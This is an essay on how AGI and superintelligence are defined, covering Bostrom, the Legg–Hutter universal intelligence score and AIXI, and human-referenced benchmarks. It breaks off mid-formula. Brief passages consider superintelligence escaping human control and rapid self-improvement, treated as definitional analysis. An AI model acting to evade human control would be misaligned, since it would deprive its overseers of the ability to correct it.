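# Defining artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: are "exceeds all human intelligence" and "beyond human control" coherent criteria?

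## What the words mean and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that roughly matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, learning and using language. Superintelligence, often called artificial superintelligence (ASI), usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. Both terms define a level of ability relative to humans, and neither has an official definition. In their IBM explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) report that academics have not agreed on exactly what would qualify as AGI.

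The word "superintelligence" is used even more loosely, because politicians have taken it up too. Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "super intelligence" was a better name for frontier AI. Used that way, the term is a new label for existing technology and sets no threshold. Sinha traces part of the problem to the word "intelligence", which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called a suitcase word. People use it to cover reasoning, perception, learning, planning and self-awareness as if they were one thing.

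Many of the largest AI organisations have made AGI a target for the next decade, and some bills of 2025 and 2026 define superintelligence partly by whether people could still control it. The two criteria in use are that a machine exceeds all human intelligence and that it is beyond human control. To judge whether either is a workable test, we first need to establish what the existing definitions require.

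### Bostrom's superintelligence

The usual starting point is *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among those fields, along with creativity in science. The idea was older, as the statistician I. J. Good had written of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Bostrom explicitly left open whether the intellect would be conscious and whether it would run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. In an *FAQ* of August 1998, he also allowed for a human brain with extra circuitry.

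Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do many things that no single person can, but he held that they are not intellects and that they do worse than one brain in many fields. His example was that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the definition that people now quote, under which an intellect is superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, used this as his working definition when he interviewed Bostrom about the book. The chess program Deep Fritz doesn't qualify because it is good only at chess. Bostrom again leaves open how the intellect is implemented and whether it is conscious. He considers several routes to superintelligence: AI software,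 the simulation of a scanned human brain, genetic selection, brain–computer interfaces, and better-organised networks of ordinary people. He thinks some are far more promising than others, but the definition excludes none of them. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Superintelligence* also leaves open whether the intellect is biological, but its definition is a little stricter, requiring performance vastly beyond that of *any* human in *all* relevant domains.

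Between 1998 and 2014 Bostrom changed the substance of his definition of superintelligence as well as its phrasing. The 1998 version excluded organisations and listed wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence had to outperform humans. By 2014 he accepted that a sufficiently enhanced organisation could qualify, and he warned readers not to include every admirable trait in the concept. He imagined an organisation that could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but could also neglect a threat to its own existence and collapse. It would still count as superintelligent if its problem-solving were good enough.

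The reference group also changes. In the famous sentence, Bostrom compares the machine with "humans", which could mean the average person. In the next chapter, he compares it with the best current human minds and concedes that the notion remains quite vague.

To reduce the vagueness, he distinguishes three forms. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. His example is a simulated brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* gives the example of an intelligence that comes up with general relativity within an hour.

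A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of anything that exists now. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our communications technology and a million times our population. If the real Earth has about seven billion people and one in ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such scientists alive at once. He would count its civilisation as a loosely integrated superintelligence, but a 50% rise in the real Earth's population would fall far short of creating one.

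A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. Nobody has experience of a mind above the human range, so Bostrom uses an analogy with other animals. A chimpanzee is bad at long-term planning because its brain lacks something ours has, and more time or more companions would not fix that. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees, elephants or dolphins.

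These forms of superintelligence differ more than their shared name suggests. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide for an online reading group on the book, compares them to ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. The guide adds that the collective form seems more like a means of becoming faster or better than a separate way of being intelligent. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side may be only slightly quicker than one. It is not obvious what a tenfold increase in quality would mean.

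One reader of the guide objected to MegaEarth. The reader wrote that the world may now have a thousand times as many trained composers as it had in the eighteenth century, but it does not have a thousand Mozarts, so the limit must lie in how a society organises and recognises talent. Others answered that earlier generations had taken the easy discoveries. Another participant said the evidence for both explanations was mostly anecdotal, which seems right. But if the reader's suspicion is correct, adding minds helps much less than Bostrom's arithmetic implies.

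Bostrom accepts that the three forms of superintelligence may have no definite ranking by what they can do directly. Speed suits long chains of sequential steps, and a collective suits work that divides into parts. He treats the forms as roughly equivalent because any one of them could in time build the other two. This equivalence concerns what superintelligences could invent, so "greatly exceeds" still covers some quite different relations between a machine and a person.

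### How "AGI" got its name

The term AGI was used in passing before it became a book title. An early use is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, about the arms races that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off. Gubrud's criterion was whether a system could replace human brains in jobs such as managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. It did not have to copy the brain's design or be conscious.

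The term spread from a later proposal. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book of papers he was collecting about machines with general intelligence. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he says his working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too provocative because narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but used it anyway. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he adds that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

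At this stage, "AGI" referred to a kind of research. In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that AGI work differed from ordinary AI in explicitly aiming to engineer general intelligence in the short term. AGI has since come to mean a level that a given system has or has not reached, so people now need a threshold, which a field of research can do without.

Today AGI usually means human-level performance on most cognitive tasks, but the details vary. Bergmann and Downie describe a system that can match or exceed people "across any task". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, defines it as performance at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system that wrote excellent software and gave sound legal advice but could not learn a new board game might meet the second definition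 but would fail the first.

### Four questions to put to a definition

Definitions of AGI and superintelligence differ mainly in whom they compare the system with, which tasks they include, what margin they require, and what conditions they add. The added conditions concern something other than performance, such as whether the system acts autonomously, rewrites its own code or escapes human control.

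| Definition | Compared with whom | On which tasks | By what margin | Added conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, Bostrom 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter | None |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom 2014 | Humans (elsewhere in the book, the best current minds) | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds | None |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Clearly exceeds, and in less time | None |
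| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | Rough parity | None |
| AGI, Bergmann and Downie | Human beings, with no group specified | Any task | Parity or better | None |

The superintelligence definitions all require a large margin over people, while the two AGI definitions require only parity. The last column is blank for all of them. Nothing in Bostrom's early or later wording concerns control, so a superintelligence that stayed in a laboratory and did exactly what its operators asked would meet his definition. Other definitions do fill that column. OpenAI's definition of AGI adds autonomy and narrows the tasks to economically valuable work. The bills that mention control add a different kind of condition, since it concerns what people can do to the system as well as what the system can do.

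The comparison group varies greatly from row to row. Bostrom's superintelligence has to outperform individuals, while the one that Genewein and colleagues describe has to outperform organisations. To illustrate their standard, they imagine tens of thousands of expert-level people who cooperate well and spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than that group, perhaps ten times faster. Under their terms, a machine that only equalled human experts at everything would fall between AGI and ASI, though they grant that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

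A system can be at parity with people in the sense that matters for the AGI label and still be far above them at most mental skills. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, the same group's guide to the opening of Bostrom's book, points out that these skills are diverse and that machines do not acquire them evenly. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, by the time a machine's worst skill reaches that standard, many of the others will be far beyond it. The first machine to qualify would therefore look "very super-human". Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman already on many tasks.

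Much depends on how people draw up that list. The guide considers defining human-level AI as AI that can replace most workers, but notes that farm machinery may have met that definition long ago, because almost everyone used to work on farms and machines replaced them. Gubrud's idea of substitution avoids this problem because he had in mind work that needs human intelligence, but someone still has to decide which work does.

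### When a criterion is coherent

"Coherent" has many meanings in philosophy. For these definitions, a criterion is coherent if it does not contradict itself, it gives a definite answer in clear cases, and someone could in principle check whether a system meets it.

No machine could satisfy a definition that requires it to outperform every human at every task. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can always force a draw, so no machine can do better than the child. Bostrom's qualifiers "virtually all" and "practically every" avoid this contradiction.

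*From AGI to ASI* addresses a subtler version of the problem. People become more capable as their tools improve. If the standard is whatever humans could achieve by any means, nothing could ever exceed them, because they could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the humans in the comparison to the technology of 2010 and ten years of work, which is not enough to build an ASI. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, but they remove the contradiction.

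A term can pass the test about clear cases even if it is vague between them. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but a man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half is not. Bostrom says he will trust readers to interpret "much faster" sensibly. Deep Fritz is plainly not a superintelligence, and neither is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that only predicts the shapes of proteins. A machine that outperformed whole research fields in their own subjects, and every other profession too, plainly would be one.

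Existing systems are hard to place between the two extremes because they have what researchers call a jagged profile, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Genewein and colleagues list, among other feats, AI's translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks, but they still judge current models not general enough to be AGI. If most real systems turn out to be jagged, a criterion that works only for systems with even abilities will not clearly classify most of them.

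It must be possible in principle to check whether a system meets the definition, but the check need not be easy. It would be impractical to assemble tens of thousands of experts for ten years, take away everything invented since 2010 and set them against a computer, but one can still say what the contest would be and what would count as winning. Existing tests for AGI are more practical. Fortune (2026) describes a framework by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues that divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and gives each model a score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. The choice of domains is debatable, but anyone can run the test again on a newer model and compare the scores.

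### What a definition states and what people predict

Meteorologists call a tropical storm a hurricane when its sustained winds reach a certain speed. They learned by observation that hurricanes flood coasts. Flooding isn't part of the definition, so a hurricane that passes harmlessly out to sea is still a hurricane.

Writers on superintelligence do not always keep definitions separate from forecasts, though Bostrom mostly does. His 1998 paper defines superintelligence and also forecasts that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. The definition would still hold if the forecast were wrong. In a 2009 passage, Bostrom argued that people who had built a superintelligence would never have to invent anything again, because the machine would "by definition" be far better at inventing than they were. That follows if invention is among the domains in which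 the machine excels. In the same passage, he described a machine that improves itself in ever faster cycles until it reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. He called this a hypothesis and allowed that the transition might instead be gradual.

Genewein and colleagues likewise leave copying out of their definition of ASI. They list it among the advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, since any program can be duplicated exactly, memories included. They also deny that an ASI would be all-knowing or all-powerful, and doubt that it would necessarily be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

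It matters in practice whether loss of control is part of the definition of superintelligence or a prediction about it. In its summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, the publisher warns that a superintelligence could become extremely powerful, "possibly beyond our control". The word "possibly" is there because Bostrom's definition leaves the question open, so people can gather evidence about it, argue over it, and try to bring about a good outcome. If superintelligence is instead defined as a system beyond human control, "superintelligence will escape our control" is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and gives no information about any machine. "Controlled superintelligence", which several companies say they are trying to build, becomes a contradiction in terms. A laboratory that had built a system far more intelligent than any person, and still controlled it, could truthfully report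 that it had not built a superintelligence.

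## The view that intelligence is one scale running past humans

Every definition compared so far measures machines against people. Another view is that intelligence should be defined without reference to people, just as temperature is defined without reference to the human body. On this view, intelligence is a single quantity that programs, animals, people and machines all have to some degree, and the scale continues past the most intelligent person. A machine exceeds all human intelligence if it scores higher than any person.

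*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gave this view its best-known mathematical form. Shane Legg had suggested the name "AGI" a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter had developed a theory of ideal learning machines. They wanted a number that depends on the system alone, whereas an IQ score measures how someone did relative to a group of other people. Relative scores work badly for machines, because some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others, and the average would shift whenever the technology improved. Designers of human tests can also assume that the person taking them has more than a set of tricks for answering IQ questions, but a program could have only those tricks, get a respectable score and be next to useless at anything else.

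### How the score works

They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one phrase: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

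One of their examples has two actions, "up" and "down". The environment gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, and each possible reward is half the size of the last, so the total can't exceed 1. An agent that always alternates gets nearly all of the available reward, while one that acts at random gets about half. With a little imagination, a game of chess or an exam can take the same form.

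The score combines the agent's results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence score. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum runs over every computable environment, meaning every one a computer program could simulate, including those with an element of chance. Legg and Hutter require the rewards in each environment to add up to no more than 1.

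The remaining part, 2^(−K(μ)), is each environment's weight. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of coin tosses almost always has a high K because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a K of 11 has a weight of 1/2,048.

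The weights have to be unequal, because infinitely many environments can't have equal shares of a finite total. Unequal weights are also Legg and Hutter's answer to the "no free lunch" theorems, which assume equal ones. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but we don't think 58 is the intelligent answer.

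*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. I.Q. puzzles reward simple answers, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more than success in complicated ones.

The score does rank some simple agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter describe a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded and usually repeats the best one. It scores higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can exploit regularities in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. A learner that also remembers its previous action scores higher still, since it can discover the alternating rule. Planning two steps ahead raises the score further.

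But the score doesn't always match what people usually mean by superintelligence. Agents and environments take turns and there is no clock, so a simulation of a person's brain that made the same choices ten thousand times faster would get the same score as the person. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would therefore not score any higher for its speed. Legg and Hutter also deliberately ignore how much computing an agent uses. They point out that we wouldn't think a rat with human-level abilities was cleverer than a human because its brain was smaller.

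The weights cause more trouble because they make complex jobs count for almost nothing. The rules and circumstances of almost any real job would take far more than a thousand bits (about 125 characters of text) to describe. Suppose a machine went from hopeless to perfect at a million such jobs and changed in no other way. Its score would rise by less than 10⁻²⁹¹. A real machine that learned all those jobs would presumably also get better at simple environments, but the example shows how little the score directly reflects the work people want done. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans, whose brains are quite specialised, might not score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms. If so, a program could outscore every person and still be unable to run a shop.

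### AIXI, the top of the scale

The upper end of the scale is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already described, and the score is based on that work. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and considers simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it adjusts the probabilities and rules out environments that could not have produced what it saw. It then calculates the expected future reward of each possible course of action across the remaining environments and takes the first step of the best one.

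No agent can score higher than AIXI, because AIXI maximises the same weighted average that defines the score. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments, because the score rewards choices that are good bets given what the agent knows, and such bets sometimes lose. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Saying "yes" wins the note, so by the thirteenth round an intelligent player says "yes" without hesitation, but this time the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived.

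Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if one could, AIXI's planning would take an impossible amount of computing. Programs can approximate it. Genewein and colleagues note that some of these approximations are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, though the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts for each small gain.

For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) admit that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter compare the problem to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, but mathematicians can run many tests and learn something from each. Researchers could likewise generate environments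 at random, try an agent in them and average the results. I think that is good enough for a criterion that must be checkable in principle.

AIXI also shows that the scale has an upper limit, since every score lies between 0 and 1. Nobody has measured where people fall on the scale, so we don't know how far it extends above them.

### Putting AGI and ASI on the scale

The view has influential supporters. Legg and Hutter both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that treats machine intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the end. *From AGI to ASI* describes its use of the score as "not literal" and doesn't calculate it for any system. It uses the score to support the belief that a general sort of intelligence can keep rising, and to justify not drawing exact boundaries, because on a continuum it matters only that AGI and ASI are far apart.

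Proponents of this view still need to say roughly where AGI and ASI fall on the scale, and they use human benchmarks to do it. AGI is set at the level of the median human, and ASI above that of a huge team of experts given ten years and the technology of 2010. The experts may come from the entire human population, and the machine has to beat the best result they could achieve, whether as a group or through one brilliant member.

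A scale of intelligence could be independent of people even though people chose which point on it to call "superintelligence". Temperature, for example, is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on people, but a fever is a temperature that is high for a human body.

The date in the definition keeps that place fixed. Without it, better tools would keep raising the human standard until people could build an ASI of their own. People with later tools might also exceed the fixed standard, so an ASI in this sense need not be beyond what humanity and its tools can do at the time.

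Genewein and colleagues considered a definition that needs no date, under which a system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people. This "human obsolescence" definition has some appeal because it depends on whether people have anything left to add. They set it aside partly because it could set a much higher bar, since people might still contribute something useful long after machines had overtaken them. A machine that outperformed entire research fields, but did better still with an occasional hint from a biologist, would not qualify. They also found the name misleading, because even if people could add no more thinking, they would still be needed to use the machine for things that people find worthwhile.

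### The choice of reference machine

The more serious difficulty is that the scale itself depends on a choice of programming language. K is the length of the shortest program, and that length varies with the language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the whole game is a one-word program. Theorists fix the language by choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, as the reference machine. Different reference machines give different values of K and therefore different weights.

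For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so switching machines changes K by at most the interpreter's length. A few hundred bits are negligible when K is in the millions. But the score uses 2^(−K), so each bit added to K halves the weight. A 100-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

A simple example shows what can go wrong. Suppose three agents perform differently only in environments A and B. On one reference machine, A has a K of 1 and B has a K of 3, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.125. A second machine swaps the two K values. One specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, another does the reverse, and the third agent earns 0.9 in both.

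| Agent | Score with the first machine | Score with the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Specialist in B | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

The two specialists swap places even though neither has changed, while the generalist comes first both times. This is roughly what Legg and Hutter expected in 2007. They acknowledged that rankings could depend on the reference machine, but thought the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents that cope with a wide range of environments, as long as the reference machines were simple.

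Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the mathematics does not guarantee this. Suppose an environment gives zero reward forever if an agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and maximum reward forever if it is any other action. A program can simulate this environment, so the environment is in the sum, and some reference machine gives it 99.9% of the total weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores almost zero, and an agent that starts with any other action scores almost 1.

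The choice of machine can also raise an agent's score. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

They also explain that prediction avoids this problem because a program that predicts a sequence finds out each time whether it was right, so a bad starting assumption leads to only a limited number of mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If AIXI starts by assigning a probability near 1 to the assumption that leaving some routine will bring zero reward forever, it will stick to the routine as long as the routine brings a tolerable reward, and never get the evidence that would correct this assumption. In one of their examples, AIXI is stuck with a routine that gets only a third of its predictions right, worse than guessing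 at random.

Another of their theorems applies to the phrase "exceeds all human intelligence". It shows that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. A machine that outperforms a person in some environments must therefore do worse in others, not merely draw as it might at noughts and crosses. Any claim that a machine is more intelligent overall needs a choice of weights for the environments or a shorter list of tasks.

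### Natural machines and human tasks

One reply is that these reference machines are rigged. A machine that assigns nearly all its weight to a trap for AIXI is not a neutral choice, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their main constructions are unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be.

Markus Müller started from the idea that a natural machine should be easy for other machines to imitate. He looked for stable probabilities that would rank all universal machines this way, but none exist. Another suggestion is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. But someone still has to choose the standard machine, and the requirement doesn't rule out the bad cases. The machine that traps AIXI in a routine needs about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, if AIXI is to abandon the routine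 only when its expected reward falls to a thousandth of the maximum. Recent theory has narrowed the search only a little. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes that any class of machines with good properties for learning must restrict the weights it allows, but this doesn't settle which machines to choose.

I think the score still has some value. Programmers would agree that some languages are more contrived than others, and a ranking that held across a dozen ordinary ones would be informative. But that ranking would depend on a judgement about which languages are ordinary, and the score was meant to avoid such judgements.

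The other reply is to narrow the set of environments. If "all computable tasks" is too broad, Genewein and colleagues suggest keeping only tasks of "current and future human interest", or giving those tasks more weight. Excluding all other tasks would remove many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. It would also remove most of the bizarre environments that Leike and Hutter's proofs rely on, such as one that gives reward forever if the agent's first move is "down", because they are of no human interest.

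This brings people back into the definition, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that they belong there. It rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale on the grounds that any measurement of intelligence needs a definite scope, and that human-relevant tasks are the only scope we can currently assess.

A measure of intelligence can take its tasks from people, though, without also taking its standard of performance from them. Humans invented the lifts in a weightlifting contest, but the scale is in kilograms and works just as well for a forklift truck.

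Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, describes a test along these lines. Each question is a sequence to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of a question is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to carry it out. The reference machine is a language model, so a rule takes more bits to state if its wording is less probable under the model, given the sequence. A model trained on human writing needs only a few words to state the Mediterranean rule, whereas a bare Turing machine would need a long program to encode the map.

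Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve models, and their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A small language model can certify questions far too hard for it to solve, because the test-maker starts from the answer. The certified questions extend about 190 bits past the level of the strongest model he tested, so the scale runs beyond every current system without anyone having to measure how well people do. But he says that his choice of machine means "fixing the representations to human culture", so a sequence is easy if its rule is easy to put into human words. He criticises another recent test, SuperARC, for trying to remove culture by using mostly strings of ones and zeros. He says the language models that took it mostly responded with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

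Restricting the tasks has a further advantage. On a limited list, one agent can be better than another at everything, and then it scores higher however the tasks are weighted. A machine that met Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI would come close to this, because it would outperform the experts on virtually every task of human interest. It could rank second only if nearly all the weight fell on the few exceptions. The claim that it exceeds human intelligence would then be quite secure, even without a natural reference machine. But if a system is far better than people at mathematics and worse at running a small business, whether it counts as more intelligent depends on the weights, and neither Kolmogorov complexity nor AIXI determines what they should be.

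## The view that AGI should be measured against people

Another way to choose the tasks and the weights is to base them on people. Supporters of this view start from the fact that people are the only known example of general intelligence. Nobody has a settled theory of general intelligence, but it would be odd to say that a machine lacked it if the machine could do everything a person can do with their mind. Researchers can also measure how well people do on a test, whereas nobody can calculate a person's universal intelligence score.

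Someone can hold this view and still believe that intelligence extends far beyond people. Shane Legg, who co-invented the universal score, also co-wrote two of the main proposals for measuring AGI against people. Those proposals compare machines with people on tasks or mental abilities. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compares them on paid work.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. To rate a system's written English, for example, they would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of that group.

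| Level | Standard | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
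| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level. A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, the best chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them "Emerging AGI". They think "Competent AGI" is the closest match for what most people had meant by AGI.

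Physical tasks can add to a system's generality, but AGI doesn't require them. How the system gets its results doesn't matter, and neither does whether anyone has put it to use. A system that can do the work of a lawyer still gets credit for it, even if the law forbids the system to practise.

Autonomy has a separate scale. At the bottom, a person does everything. Above that, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads the work, and finally an agent that acts alone. More capable systems make the higher levels practical, but people choose which level to use. Under this scheme, an ASI that a laboratory used only as a consultant would still be an ASI. Even the top level of autonomy doesn't imply a loss of control, because Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous system acts as people want without constant supervision and consults them when appropriate.

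The scheme's main gap is that it has no list of tasks and no pass mark. "Most" could mean 51% of tasks or 95%, and a system with uneven abilities might be Competent by one standard and Emerging by the other. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are also inconsistent and we still consider them generally intelligent. They left the exact figure to future research and the choice of tasks to a wider group of researchers.

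The scheme also has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose several levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

Percentiles have an upper limit, which matters more for superintelligence than for AGI. Level 5 requires a system to outperform everyone but sets no margin. A machine slightly better than the best person at each task would count as an ASI under this definition but not under Bostrom's, which requires it to "greatly exceed" people. A machine a thousand times better would get the same Level 5 rating. Morris and colleagues add that an ASI might have skills that people lack, such as communicating with animals. By their definition, a machine with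 such a skill outperforms all humans at it, but a percentile can't measure how good the machine is.

### Ten abilities from human testing

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the research on testing people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on that research. It defines an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and uses psychologists' classification of human abilities to make this measurable.

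The classification is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which is based on a statistical method called factor analysis. Psychologists give many people many different tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on others, psychologists infer that the tests draw on a common ability. More than a century of this work has produced a hierarchy in which narrow abilities, such as remembering a story, belong to broad ones, such as long-term memory. The designers of most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

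Hendrycks and colleagues score a machine in four steps:

1. They take ten broad abilities and give each one 10 points out of 100.
2. They divide those points among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction gets 4 points, deduction 2, understanding other people's beliefs 2, planning 1 and adapting to unstated rules 1.
3. They describe tasks for each narrow ability. One asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of Pringles is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy.
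4. They judge how well the machine does the tasks and add up the points. A total of 100 means AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues marked two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
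| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but nothing for storing long-term memories. A memory question might ask for the main conflict in a film the user showed the system last weekend. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that developers freeze a model after training, so it can't learn anything lasting from its conversations. The low mark for speed is more surprising, because GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than people. Those skills account for only 3 of the 10 points, and GPT-5 got nothing for the rest, which include reacting to images and moving a mouse pointer.

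These figures are now old. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also relied on the original paper's scores. The total of 57 is therefore a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. In October 2025, Khoja, who worked on the definition, forecast a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

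### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

Giving ten abilities equal weight and adding up the points is the same as taking their average, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 with no ability to store memories, a condition they compare to amnesia. They say equal weights are only one reasonable choice and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

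Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system needs adequate ability in every domain, and that the average should penalise imbalance. The proposal uses a family of averages with an adjustable setting, p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

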